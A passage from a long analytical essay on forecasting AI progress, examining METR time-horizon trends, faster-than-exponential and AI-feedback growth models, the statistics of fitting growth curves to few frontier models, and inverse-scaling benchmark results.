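The relation between the two exponents is a better test of the theory than the power law itself, because researchers had known about the power law for years when they proposed the theory. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla data and found an exponent of 0.348 for parameters. The theory then predicts an exponent of 0.258 for text, but the fitted value is 0.366. This counts against the simplest version of the theory. Assuming that rare skills take up more parameters than common ones could reconcile the theory with these values, but it would then no longer predict this relation.

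The theory has done best on artificial problems. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on a collection of logic tasks whose frequencies followed a power law, and found that the networks learned individual tasks suddenly while total loss fell smoothly. Nam, Fonseca, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws in the multitask sparse parity problem*, derived formulas for this kind of problem that, with one fitted parameter, captured when networks learned successive skills. These experiments confirm that the mathematics works when the premises hold, but they can't establish that ordinary language is made of such skills.

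Results from real language models are less clear. Michaud and colleagues found that as models grew, loss dropped abruptly on some individual tokens but declined gradually on many others. They suggested that predicting the tokens with gradual declines draws on several skills at once. That may well be true, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because both abrupt and gradual declines are now consistent with it.

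### An unlimited time horizon

METR's note on the limits of its method mentions an argument that growth in time horizons must eventually become faster than exponential. If artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can do any intellectual work people can do, however long it takes, then its success rate would not fall to 50 percent at any task length, and its time horizon would be unlimited. If developers ever build such a system, the horizon will have gone from finite to unlimited in a finite time. Exponential growth can't do that, because any finite period contains a finite number of doublings. Ten years of doubling every four months, for example, is 30 doublings.

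The doublings must therefore come faster and faster. In the simplest version, the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before. If r is below 1, all the doublings together take d/(1−r) months. If d is 4 and r is 0.9, the horizon becomes unlimited after 40 months.

The axis here is time horizon against date, and the curve depends heavily on r. Starting from the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, ten doublings would reach about six years of full-time human work. If the first takes four months, the time needed is:

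| Each doubling, compared with the previous one | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 10 percent shorter | 26 months |
| The same length | 40 months |
| 10 percent longer | 64 months |

The forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has a parameter of this kind. According to METR, changing it can move the predicted arrival of the first "Automated Coder", an AI system able to take over all of an AI company's programming, from 2028 to 2050. METR adds that there is little data on what the value should be.

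One weak point in the argument is the move from "as good as people" to "unlimited", because people don't have unlimited horizons on METR's tasks. Ord noted that, on METR's chart of human results, people succeeded at about 50 percent of tasks lasting an hour and a half and still more than 20 percent of those lasting 12 hours. These figures probably understate what people can do, since contractors often failed for reasons unrelated to ability, but an AI system that only matched the figures would have a finite horizon.

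The argument also conflicts with the assumption of a constant risk of failure. Under Ord's formula, the horizon is finite unless that risk is zero. To have an unlimited horizon, a system would have to notice and repair its mistakes so well that its success rate leveled off above 50 percent as tasks got longer. Researchers could look for this leveling off without waiting for the trend in horizons over time to bend.

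The argument itself gives no date for the speed-up, so it is hard to say what trend in horizons would count against it. METR found that an exponential curve fit its horizons up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a fixed date. That is evidence against the speed-up starting early, but it could still start later, after any number of years of steady exponential growth.

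A forecast with dates is easier to check. One curve published with *AI 2027* showed the 80 percent horizon reaching about four hours at the end of 2025. In August 2025, tdko argued that GPT-5's 25-minute horizon was strong evidence against that curve. One of the forecasters replied that the curve was a simplified version of their model, and that GPT-5's result did not strongly contradict the model's own faster-than-exponential path. The reply may have been fair, but it left readers unsure which curve to check.

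### AI that speeds up AI research

A different route to faster-than-exponential growth goes through the research process. Economists of innovation use an equation of this form:

growth rate of A = c·E^λ·A^(−β)

A is the level of AI ability, E is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. It is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work. The exponent β, which is unrelated to the slope in METR's formula, measures how much harder each further advance becomes.

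As long as people do the research, effort E grows only as fast as companies hire. If E grows at a steady n percent a year, A settles into growth of λn/β percent a year, because at that pace the extra effort exactly offsets the extra difficulty. A plot of log A against time is then a straight line.

Suppose AI systems do the research, so E is proportional to A. Substituting this into the equation makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth then accelerates only if λ is greater than β. It stays exponential if they are equal and slows down if λ is smaller.

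With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, each doubling of ability takes 13 percent less time than the one before, and A becomes infinite after about 7.7 times the length of the first doubling. Swapping the two values makes each doubling take 15 percent longer than the one before.

The predicted acceleration depends heavily on the assumption that effort is proportional to ability. Research also requires experiments, which require chips, and the supply of chips doesn't grow just because AI systems get better. If effort grows only as the square root of ability, the exponent becomes λ/2 − β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, growth then slows down instead of accelerating.

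E is proportional to A only if doubling A doubles useful research effort, and nobody has shown that doubling the time horizon, the number of hours on the vertical axis, does so. If the horizon is proportional to some power of A, its growth rate is a fixed multiple of A's, and the two curves accelerate together. If the relationship is more complicated, the horizon could accelerate without any feedback, or feedback could exist without showing up in the horizon's growth.

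The theory would be seriously weakened if AI systems supplied a rapidly growing share of research effort, other inputs kept growing as before, and progress still didn't speed up. An acceleration would be harder to interpret, even setting aside how much AI now contributes inside the companies, because extra spending on chips can also speed up progress. And when λ exceeds β, the equation gives doubling times that shrink by a constant factor, exactly as in the simple unlimited-horizon curve with r = 2^(−(λ−β)), so a curve of that shape wouldn't show which of the two arguments was right.

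### When a matching curve is evidence

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if one theory is true, divided by its probability if a rival is true. The odds between the theories after the result equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 10 is substantial evidence for the first theory. A result that is equally probable under both theories has a ratio of 1 and does not change the odds, even if it fits the first theory closely.

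GPT-5's 80 percent horizon, for example, would be 44 minutes under a constant risk and 21 minutes under a falling risk with Hamilton's typical κ. METR estimated 25 minutes, with an interval of 8 to 65. If we treat that interval as ordinary measurement error on a logarithmic scale and ignore the uncertainty in the 50 percent horizon, METR's estimate is about 1.7 times as probable under the falling risk as under the constant one. Someone who had thought the two equally likely would then give the falling risk a probability of about 62 percent.

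Ten models with the same result would give odds of about 150 to 1 if each were an independent test. But the models all attempted much the same tasks, and METR fitted the same type of curve to each, so the true odds are much lower.

A match between prediction and data is almost no evidence for a theory when rival theories predict the same result. Ord pointed out that a constant risk explains why the 50 and 80 percent horizons grow at the same pace, since halving the risk per minute doubles both. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* did find nearly equal doubling times, 207 and 204 days. However, a logistic curve that moves to the right without changing its slope also doubles both horizons together, and so does a Weibull curve with a fixed κ, so the likelihood ratio between these theories is about 1.

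### Three theories, one horizon curve

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that the same is true of the whole dispute over whether an agent's risk of failure is constant or falling, because METR's longer tasks are different tasks from its shorter ones.

Suppose an agent's risk of failure is constant within each task, but half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. The agent succeeds on 72 percent of one-hour tasks. If the same constant risk applied to every task, it would succeed on less than 4 percent of ten-hour tasks. It actually succeeds on 25 percent, nearly all of them easy ones. An analyst who saw only the averages would wrongly conclude that the agent's risk falls as it works.

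Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao turned it into a theorem about a family of models in which every task has its own difficulty and the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. Let k describe how risk changes within a single task, as κ does for the averages. A logistic horizon curve with slope β can then come from any k greater than or equal to β. GPT-5's slope of about 0.8 is therefore consistent with a risk that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. So Hamilton's estimates, which describe the averages, didn't give Ord enough reason to abandon a constant risk.

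No number of additional tasks, each attempted once, would settle the matter, but running the agent twice on every task could help. If tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, two runs on the same task will usually have the same outcome. Here are the probabilities from Zhao's formula at the 50 percent horizon, for a curve with a slope of 0.8:

| Risk within a task | One run succeeds | Both runs succeed | The two runs agree |
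|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.8) | 50% | 33% | 67% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 50% | 36% | 73% |
| Rising (k = 2) | 50% | 43% | 86% |

The theories make the same predictions for one run of each task, so distinguishing them requires at least two. If an agent attempted each of 100 tasks of this length twice and got the same outcome both times on 86 of them, that result would be about 140 times as probable under the rising-risk theory as under the constant-risk theory.

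METR already runs its tasks several times. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a system's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83 percent of cases, compared with the roughly 60 percent expected if the runs were independent. Zhao applied the two-run method to METR's data and, in the main analyses, found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model. For all five of the strongest models in METR's older data, the results pointed to a rising risk. The pattern was weaker in the newer data, and it disappeared among the strongest models when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on.

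Even repeated runs are ambiguous, because the method treats the first hour of a ten-hour task as if it were a one-hour task, and the start of a long task might be harder. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic. The language model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to 48 steps. In a follow-up experiment, the longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused most of the drop.

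If METR's long tasks are also harder from the beginning, the risk could appear to rise in its data when it does not. To help separate the two explanations, researchers could record whether an agent is still on track at a fixed checkpoint in short and long versions of the same task.

### Severe tests

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) that a successful prediction supports a theory only if it was risky, meaning that people who didn't accept the theory would have expected something else. Ord's original hypothesis met this standard because it predicted a specific ratio, 0.32, and could easily have been wrong. But the prediction also assumed that the tasks were equally hard per minute, so if it failed, that assumption could be wrong instead of the hypothesis.

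In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo holds that a claim has passed a severe test only if, were the claim false, the test would very probably have produced a result that fit it less well. This requirement addresses a weakness of likelihood ratios, which is that someone who has seen the data can always invent a rival hypothesis that makes those data certain.

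The Weibull curve is a mild example, because κ can be chosen to reproduce any ratio between the 80 and 50 percent horizons. A match obtained by fitting κ to GPT-5's two horizons is therefore not evidence for the curve. Using the κ of earlier models to predict a new model's results would test it.

Ord made a similar prediction. Before Hamilton analyzed Claude Opus 4.5, Ord was "quite sure" that its κ would be closer to the human value, because its 50 percent horizon was excellent and its 80 percent horizon was only average. Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for other AI agents. Ord was puzzled and suggested noise in the data as one possible reason.

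The prediction tested in the Project Euler study failed more clearly. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had proposed that as problems get harder, the effort AI systems need grows much faster than the effort humans need. The study expressed this as an equation in which AI effort, measured in tokens generated per correct answer, is proportional to human time raised to the power b. Gowers's proposal implies that b is above 1, but it was below 1 for 20 of 25 AI configurations. For GPT-5.4, b was 0.64, so a puzzle that took people ten times as long required only about 4.4 times as many tokens.

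Even this result is open to question, because the study counted only puzzles that a system solved at least half the time. That excludes puzzles where its search may have had little chance of succeeding. Lowering the threshold to a quarter of attempts raised GPT-5.4's exponent to 0.75, still well below 1.

Researchers could also test the theory of AI feedback this way. They would have to estimate λ and β from years when people did nearly all the research, and publish the acceleration those values imply before measuring it. If they chose λ and β afterward, they could fit almost any acceleration or slowdown.

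## Telling growth shapes apart with few data points

Data can contradict a prediction made in advance only if they are precise enough, and frontier curves contain few points. METR's January 2026 update, for example, has 11 models that were the best available when released. A steady trend, an accelerating one and one about to level off can all fit so few points closely.

### How precisely a few models fix a slope

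Suppose that n models come out at even intervals over T years, and that researchers plot the logarithm of each model's time horizon against its release date. The points scatter around a straight line with a standard deviation of s. The standard error of the fitted slope, which is its typical distance from the true slope, is then

s·√(12(n − 1) / (n(n + 1))) / T

With logarithms to base 2, the slope is the number of doublings per year. For example, the true rate might be three doublings a year, or one every four months, with a scatter of half a doubling, which puts a typical model about 40 percent above the line or 30 percent below it. Six models in one year would then give the slope a standard error of 0.60 doublings a year. With so few points, a 95 percent interval extends 2.8 standard errors each way. Even an exactly correct estimate would have an interval from 1.3 to 4.7 doublings a year,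 or a doubling time of 2.6 to 9 months.

With 24 models over four years, the standard error falls to 0.085 and the interval narrows to between 3.8 and 4.2 months. Most of the improvement comes from the longer period, because making the period four times as long divides the error by four, while using four times as many models only roughly halves it.

The formula assumes that each model's deviation from the line is independent of the others. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so if one lies above the line, the others probably do too. Some models may also share the same pre-trained model. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) noticed that two unreleased models in a chart of Anthropic's models had the same dates as public ones and nearly the same scores, and took them to be versions of the same pre-trained models. If the six models in the example were three such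 pairs, there would be only three independent points, and the 95 percent interval would be too wide to rule out zero growth.

Detecting a change in the growth rate takes far more data than measuring the rate. Comparing the first two years of a four-year record with the last two requires fitting two lines, each to half the models over half the time span. Each slope has about 2.8 times the error of a single slope fitted to all the models, and the difference between the two has four times the error of that single slope. With 24 models over four years, the rate would have to change by about 0.7 doublings a year for the change to be statistically significant at the 95 percent level. With six models in one year, it would have to change by more than 10 doublings a year.

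### Why a ceiling stays hidden

Growth that levels off often follows a logistic curve, also called a sigmoid:

h(t) = K / (1 + 2^(−(t − t₀)/d))

Here h is the time horizon, K is the ceiling it approaches, and d is the early doubling time. The inflection point is at date t₀, when the horizon reaches half its ceiling and the curve changes from bending upward to bending downward. Long before t₀, the curve is almost the same as the exponential K·2^((t − t₀)/d). The table shows how the two diverge.

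| Early doubling times left before the inflection | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve as a share of the matching exponential | 97% | 89% | 80% | 67% | 50% |

If the doubling time is four months, the logistic curve is 11 percent below the exponential a year before the inflection. A single model's usual scatter is about three times as large as that gap. A year after the inflection, the exponential is nine times as high as the logistic curve.

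The percentage shortfall always equals h/K, the horizon's share of its ceiling. A horizon of 10 hours would be 10 percent below the exponential if the ceiling were 100 hours (two and a half working weeks), and 0.1 percent below it if the ceiling were 10,000 hours (five working years). Data too noisy to reveal a 10 percent shortfall can't distinguish between these two ceilings.

METR does not fit a logistic curve to its time horizons, for much the same reason. When only the left side of the curve is available, small differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. METR also argues that a logistic curve fits poorly because growth has shown no sign of slowing, but this rules out only low ceilings. The latest horizon would fall at least half a doubling short of the exponential only if the ceiling were less than about 3.4 times that horizon, so a higher ceiling could easily go unnoticed.

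### METR's trend and its starting date

METR's original paper, from March 2025, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that this exponential trend fit the data much better than a straight line in hours. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR also noted that progress might have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months, but only six data points supported the faster rate. In the example above, six models in a year gave an interval of 2.6 to 9 months for the doubling time, which includes both the faster estimate and the original seven months.

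In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. These figures suggest a steady speed-up, but estimates from single years are noisy. If the true doubling time stayed at four months for four years, with six models a year and the same scatter as before, the fastest year would on average appear to have a doubling time of 3.3 months and the slowest 5 months. Choosing the starting date after looking at the chart is therefore likely to exaggerate the change.

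METR's January 2026 update, Time Horizon 1.1, changed the tasks as well as adding new ones. METR gives these doubling times for the two versions:

| Models included | Original tasks | Updated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 196-day figure in the right-hand column uses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because METR did not retest those models. Forecasts depend heavily on the starting date. On the updated tasks, the horizon grows 3.6-fold a year if the trend starts in 2019, 6.9-fold if it starts in 2023 and about 17-fold if it starts in 2024.

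The new tasks made the line steeper because they cut the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55 and 11 percent. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Changing the tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by 21 percent, while varying the human completion times in ErnestScribbler's checks moved the doubling time by less than 10 percent.

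The change in tasks affects the evidence that the trend has bent at all. On the original tasks, the 95 percent interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 129 to 211 days, which includes the long-run figure of 196. On the updated tasks, the interval is 107 to 161 days, which excludes it. METR calculated both intervals by resampling tasks and runs, so they leave out the error that comes from having few models. With eleven models over 2.7 years and a scatter of half a doubling, that error alone would give an interval of about 114 to 153 days. The bend around 2024 is probably real, but its size is much less certain than a doubling time in days suggests.

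Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes that can also bend the curve. Steadily improving systems would pass through it quickly, so their horizons would seem to jump. This problem would affect horizons corrected for the flat stretch, but METR's published horizons largely avoid it.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months in the November 2026 measurements by Kinniment and colleagues. The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take people about a work week. The 3.6-month doubling time, or about 110 days, is inside the interval that METR gave in January for models since 2023, so it supports the faster trend but doesn't show that growth has sped up again.

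### A sigmoid with its inflection in 2025

METR's exponential trend has an R² of 0.98, but that isn't strong evidence that the growth is exponential. R² compares the scatter around a line with the total spread of the data, and time horizons have grown so much since 2019 that a straight line on a log scale would get a high R² for many rising curves. Even if the growth rate doubled halfway through a noise-free series, the line would have an R² of 0.97.

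In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that a plateau was about as well supported as continued exponential growth. METR had reported that a sigmoid fitted to its data had an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and put the inflection point at June 6, 2025, eight months before their paper. They did this to show how fragile the existing forecasts were, not to offer their own.

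They also proposed a reason for growth to slow down. In their model, the horizon is a product of two parts:

h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

The base part is what a model can do without reasoning, and the reasoning part is zero for models that don't reason. The numbers γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part contributes. If each part follows its own sigmoid, a new technology can keep total growth going while an older one levels off. In the fit, base ability reaches its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning reaches its own in June 2026.

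Ge and colleagues proved a theorem about a simplified version, in which several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflections are multiplied. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection, grows at a falling rate until the last one, and then levels off. Its growth rate can never rise, but the fitted model's can, because of the 1 in its second factor. In the fitted model, reasoning makes little difference to the horizon at first, then raises its growth rate for a while.

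The evidence that the sigmoids fit better is weak. Ge and colleagues compared the curves by their mean squared error on the horizons themselves, without taking logarithms:

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 |
| Product model with sigmoids | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Product model with flexible splines | 512 |
| Product model with exponentials | 2,875 |

On this scale, the last few models dominate the squared error, so a curve can score well while fitting most of the history badly. Missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173-minute horizon by 18 minutes, or about 10 percent, gives a squared error of 324. Predicting a horizon of zero for the first GPT-4, whose actual horizon was 5.4 minutes, gives an error of only 29.

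The curves were also fitted differently. Ge and colleagues chose the single sigmoid to make this error as small as possible, while METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms. If γ₂ is close to zero, the product of exponentials becomes an ordinary exponential like METR's, yet its error is more than eight times as large. That difference must come from the fitting method rather than the shape. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the fits are not directly comparable and that their product model has more parameters than METR's curve. They also measured every error on the same AI models they had used for fitting, which tends to favor flexible curves.

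The single sigmoid did not fit later models. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The best models released around that point, in June 2025, had horizons of roughly 100 minutes on METR's original tasks, which puts the ceiling near 200 minutes. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, and Cotra gives a 95 percent interval that starts at 5.3 hours. METR measured this model on its updated tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage would put it at about 5.2 hours, still slightly below the interval. By November 2026, the best models had horizons of about a work week.

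The product model is harder to dismiss. Its estimated dates imply that growth should have been slowing by late 2026, and a doubling time of 3.6 months shows no slowdown. But Ge and colleagues hold that new breakthroughs can sustain exponential growth, so a defender could add another sigmoid for whatever came after reasoning. This version can be tested only if its defenders say in advance what counts as a breakthrough.

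### Four shapes with the same fit

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* addresses the same question more carefully, using a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of METR's tasks and the ability of the AI systems together. Ability in the model can follow one of four curves over time. A linear curve corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, a quadratic one to faster-than-exponential growth, and a saturating one to growth with a ceiling. The fourth is a power law, which can curve upward or downward.

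All four curves predicted observations left out of the fit to METR's updated data about equally well, but their forecasts were much further apart. The table shows the average predicted dates for two 50 percent horizons, with 95 percent intervals. The 125-year threshold comes from the AI Futures Project's work on when AI could take over programming.

| Growth in ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
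|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |

The saturating curve almost never reached either threshold. The choice of shape moves the later date by about two and a half years, and the data give little basis for preferring one shape. The intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats human completion times as exact.

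The power law allowed for slower-than-exponential growth, but its estimated exponent gave no evidence of it. A fifth curve, which reaches infinity on a particular date, was uninformative because the data barely changed the analyst's initial assumption about that date. The linear curve gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months.

In the comments, a member of METR's staff objected that the analysis left out models from before 2023, and guessed that over the whole period the best fits would be the linear curve and a power law that curves slightly upward. Refitting with the older models changed little, except that it made a bend around 2024 visible. No single smooth curve fit it well, and the analysis didn't try a line with a breakpoint.

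Leaving out scattered observations mainly tests how well a curve predicts values between the remaining data points. Forecasters need to know how well it predicts values beyond the last one, and a curve that fills gaps accurately can still extrapolate badly.

### Eight shapes tested on later models

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests how well each curve predicts later results. The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff date, measured its error on later models, then added one more observation and repeated this. They chose the average error over the six months after each cutoff as their main measure before running the comparison.

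They used four measures of ability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50 percent horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each one they tried eight shapes:

- a single straight line;
- separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models;
- a line that may change slope once, if the better fit justifies the extra parameters;
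- a line with a slight upward bend, which grows with the logarithm of time;
- a quadratic curve;
- a power law;
- an exponential;
- a hyperbola.

Because the METR data were already in logarithms, a straight line fitted to them means exponential growth in hours, and an exponential curve means that the rate of doubling also grows exponentially.

On three of the four measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best, but the data covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which is too little for a reliable test.

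Epoch AI also tested how easily the ranking could change by removing one observation, or a tenth of the days, at a time. It kept every curve that beat the original top-ranked curve in at least 5 percent of trials. Several accelerating curves remained on each measure, so Epoch AI could establish that progress had sped up, but not by exactly how much.

Two features of the design limit what the comparison can show. The researchers required all the smooth curves, including the quadratic and the power law, to be straight or to accelerate, so the comparison tested for a speed-up but not for a gradual approach to a ceiling like the one Ge and colleagues proposed. The winning shape also benefited from hindsight, because the tests on the ECI start with data up to June 2024, three months before the first reasoning models, when nobody could have known to draw a separate line for them.

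The one-time jump makes a change of slope harder to detect. Suppose a new model comes out every two months, results scatter around the trend by half a doubling, and researchers know the earlier trend and the date of the change exactly. The table shows how long they would have to wait for an 80 percent chance of detecting, at the usual 5 percent significance level, that growth had become twice as fast.

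| Change in doubling time | If there was no jump | If there may also have been a jump |
|---|---|---|
| From 4 months to 2 | 6 months (3 models) | 10 months (5 models) |
| From 7 months to 3.5 | 8 months (4 models) | 14 months (7 models) |

If a jump is possible, the first high scores could reflect either a jump or a steeper slope, and only scores from later models can distinguish them. Telling them apart takes even longer in practice because the date of the change and the earlier slope are uncertain and the models are related to one another.

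### Which models get onto the curve

If the number of competing models grows, keeping only the record-setters can make progress look faster than it was. The better of two similar models will on average score 0.56 standard deviations above their shared mean, and the best of ten will score 1.54 above it. If the standard deviation is half a doubling, going from two competitors to ten within a year raises the record by almost an extra half doubling, even if the typical model stays on trend. A doubling time of four months would then appear to be 3.4 months.

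The extra growth that scatter adds to a curve of record scores is an illusion if the scatter is measurement error. If it reflects real differences between models, users do have a better model available, but the gain comes from more attempts and doesn't mean the typical attempt is improving faster. With measurement error, a lucky score also keeps slightly better models off the curve until one of them beats it.

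Frequent releases can also distort the comparison of curves. A developer that releases five small updates in a year contributes more points than one that releases the same total improvement at once, so that year gets more weight in the fit. Epoch AI dealt with this by building its dataset in four ways. The first used only record-setting models. The second used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The third used the best score available on each day, and the fourth used daily values from straight lines drawn between successive records. The overall conclusion held in all four versions.

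None of these methods can supply data for models that nobody measured. METR warns that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models, and in May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among recent models without a time horizon. It prioritizes models that it needs to assess for risks from autonomous AI. If people tend to expect those models to be exceptional, the chart will underrepresent ordinary ones.

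### The latest ECI scores

On the ECI, the later slope is 2.3 times the earlier one, a ratio within the range Epoch AI found in April. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, about 6 points above a line drawn from Claude Fable 5 at the existing rate of 14 points a year.

How much this changes the trend depends on how the trend is calculated. A line through the scores of those two models alone rises about 28 points a year, which would mean that the rate of progress had doubled again. A line fitted to all the reasoning models changes much less. If there had been 11 earlier records, spread evenly since September 2024, a twelfth that was 6 points above the trend would raise the fitted slope from 14 to only about 15 points a year. One high score is weak evidence of a new trend, and it could equally be a jump.

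The same problem arises with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index. METR studied the company's progress on it in a November 2026 report. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's estimate of the rate of progress as roughly twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the finding as a doubling compared with the previous twelve months, and adds that METR had to redact most of the evidence it found most informative.

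Shortly afterward, dprkay redrew METR's chart with different models and starting dates. A jump combined with a change of slope also fits well, although METR had ruled out a jump alone. When dprkay included only the largest models of each period (Opus, then the more capable Mythos) and allowed a jump when Mythos arrived, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the new slope ten weeks after the first Mythos model gave a ratio of 1.69. Both ratios are below METR's central estimate but well inside its interval.

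The choice of model family also changes the slope. Without the Mythos models, the recent trend was 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 points for Mythos. The two trends can't both continue for long, because the weaker family would soon overtake the stronger one. dprkay thinks the smaller models may be catching up by learning from the output of Mythos. If so, their trend partly reflects them closing the gap with Mythos, and extending it would overstate future progress at the frontier.

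Other measures don't all change trend at the same time. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note from December 5, 2026, about OpenAI's data on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity breaks from its earlier trend in these data, while the ECI and another capability index, the MCI, stay on theirs. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Whether AI progress appears to have recently changed pace can therefore depend on the measure, as well as on the choice of models and dates.

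## Fixing the direction of the curve before seeing the data

Anyone who chooses the measure, the models and the starting date after looking at the results can find a curve to support almost any claim about the pace of AI progress. Stating the expected direction of the curve beforehand removes much of that freedom, but "direction" can mean three different things.

### Sign, curvature and position

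The sign of a curve is whether performance rises or falls as scale grows. Its curvature is whether the slope rises or falls, which depends on how the vertical axis is scaled. Its position is whether it lies above or below a reference trend, such as a line fitted to earlier models.

Suppose three models trained with 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 operations score 40, 52 and 60 percent on a benchmark, and a forecast based on smaller models was 40, 48 and 56 percent. Performance is rising, the slope is falling, and the two larger models are above the forecast. Someone who had predicted only that "scaling will matter" could cite any of these facts as a success. They could also have claimed success if performance had fallen, the slope had risen, or the larger models had scored below the forecast, so the prediction fits all eight combinations of these outcomes.

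Researchers can also agree about a curve but describe its direction differently. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* reports the result in its title for people who read one AI-written message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied conversations and fitted a straight line, in which each tenfold increase in training compute moved opinions by a further 1.59 percentage points. That line also shows diminishing returns, because it is straight only on a logarithmic compute axis. The first extra 1.59 points requires additional compute equal to nine times the original amount, and the next 1.59 requires ninety times.

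### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Most benchmark scores improve as language models grow. In 2022, a group of researchers offered prizes for tasks on which larger models do worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. The contest ran from June 27 to October 27, according to *Inverse Scaling Prize*, the organizers' announcement of the winners.

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest in which entrants submitted at least 300 test questions, an explanation of why larger models should do worse on them, and a plot of results for GPT-3 models. Crowd workers checked the answers to the winning tasks, because marking wrong answers as right can produce inverse scaling.

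The contestants had therefore seen GPT-3's results before they submitted their predictions, and GPT-3 came in only four sizes. Four scores can fall in 24 orders, and in one of them every larger model does worse. If size made no difference and the scores varied only by chance, a contestant who tried 24 tasks would find one such decline on average.

To guard against this, the organizers also tested the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind. One of the Anthropic series had eight sizes, and the chance of a decline at every step by luck alone is 1 in 40,320. The standard for winning was lower, requiring only an "approximately monotonic" decline on public models and inverse scaling on some of the private ones. Contestants also received their first-round results on the private models and could revise their entries for the second round, so those models were not completely unseen.

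The organizers received 99 submissions and gave 11 of them third prizes of $5,000 each. They awarded no second or grand prizes, largely because the entries didn't demonstrate serious enough real-world consequences.

In one winning task, Resisting Correction, the model has to repeat a sentence exactly, including a typo, but larger models more often corrected it. Another, Hindsight Neglect, describes bets and asks whether taking them was the right decision. In the worked examples, good bets win and bad bets lose. The final question breaks this pattern. For example, a bet with a 94 percent chance of losing 50 dollars and a 6 percent chance of gaining 5 happens to win. Small models performed at chance, but starting at about 10^22 training operations, models in several series fell below chance, apparently because they had learned to judge a bet by its outcome.

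### Curves that turned upward again

The largest model in the contest had been trained with about 5.6 × 10^23 operations. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the same tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had used 2.5 × 10^24. Only four of the 11 tasks still showed inverse scaling. Performance on six was U-shaped, falling and then rising, and on one it improved throughout.

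Wei and colleagues suggested that these tasks contain an easier "distractor" task. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the distractor, and large models recognize what the question really requires. A simple formula for a question with two options captures the idea:

accuracy = (1 − d)/2 + d·q

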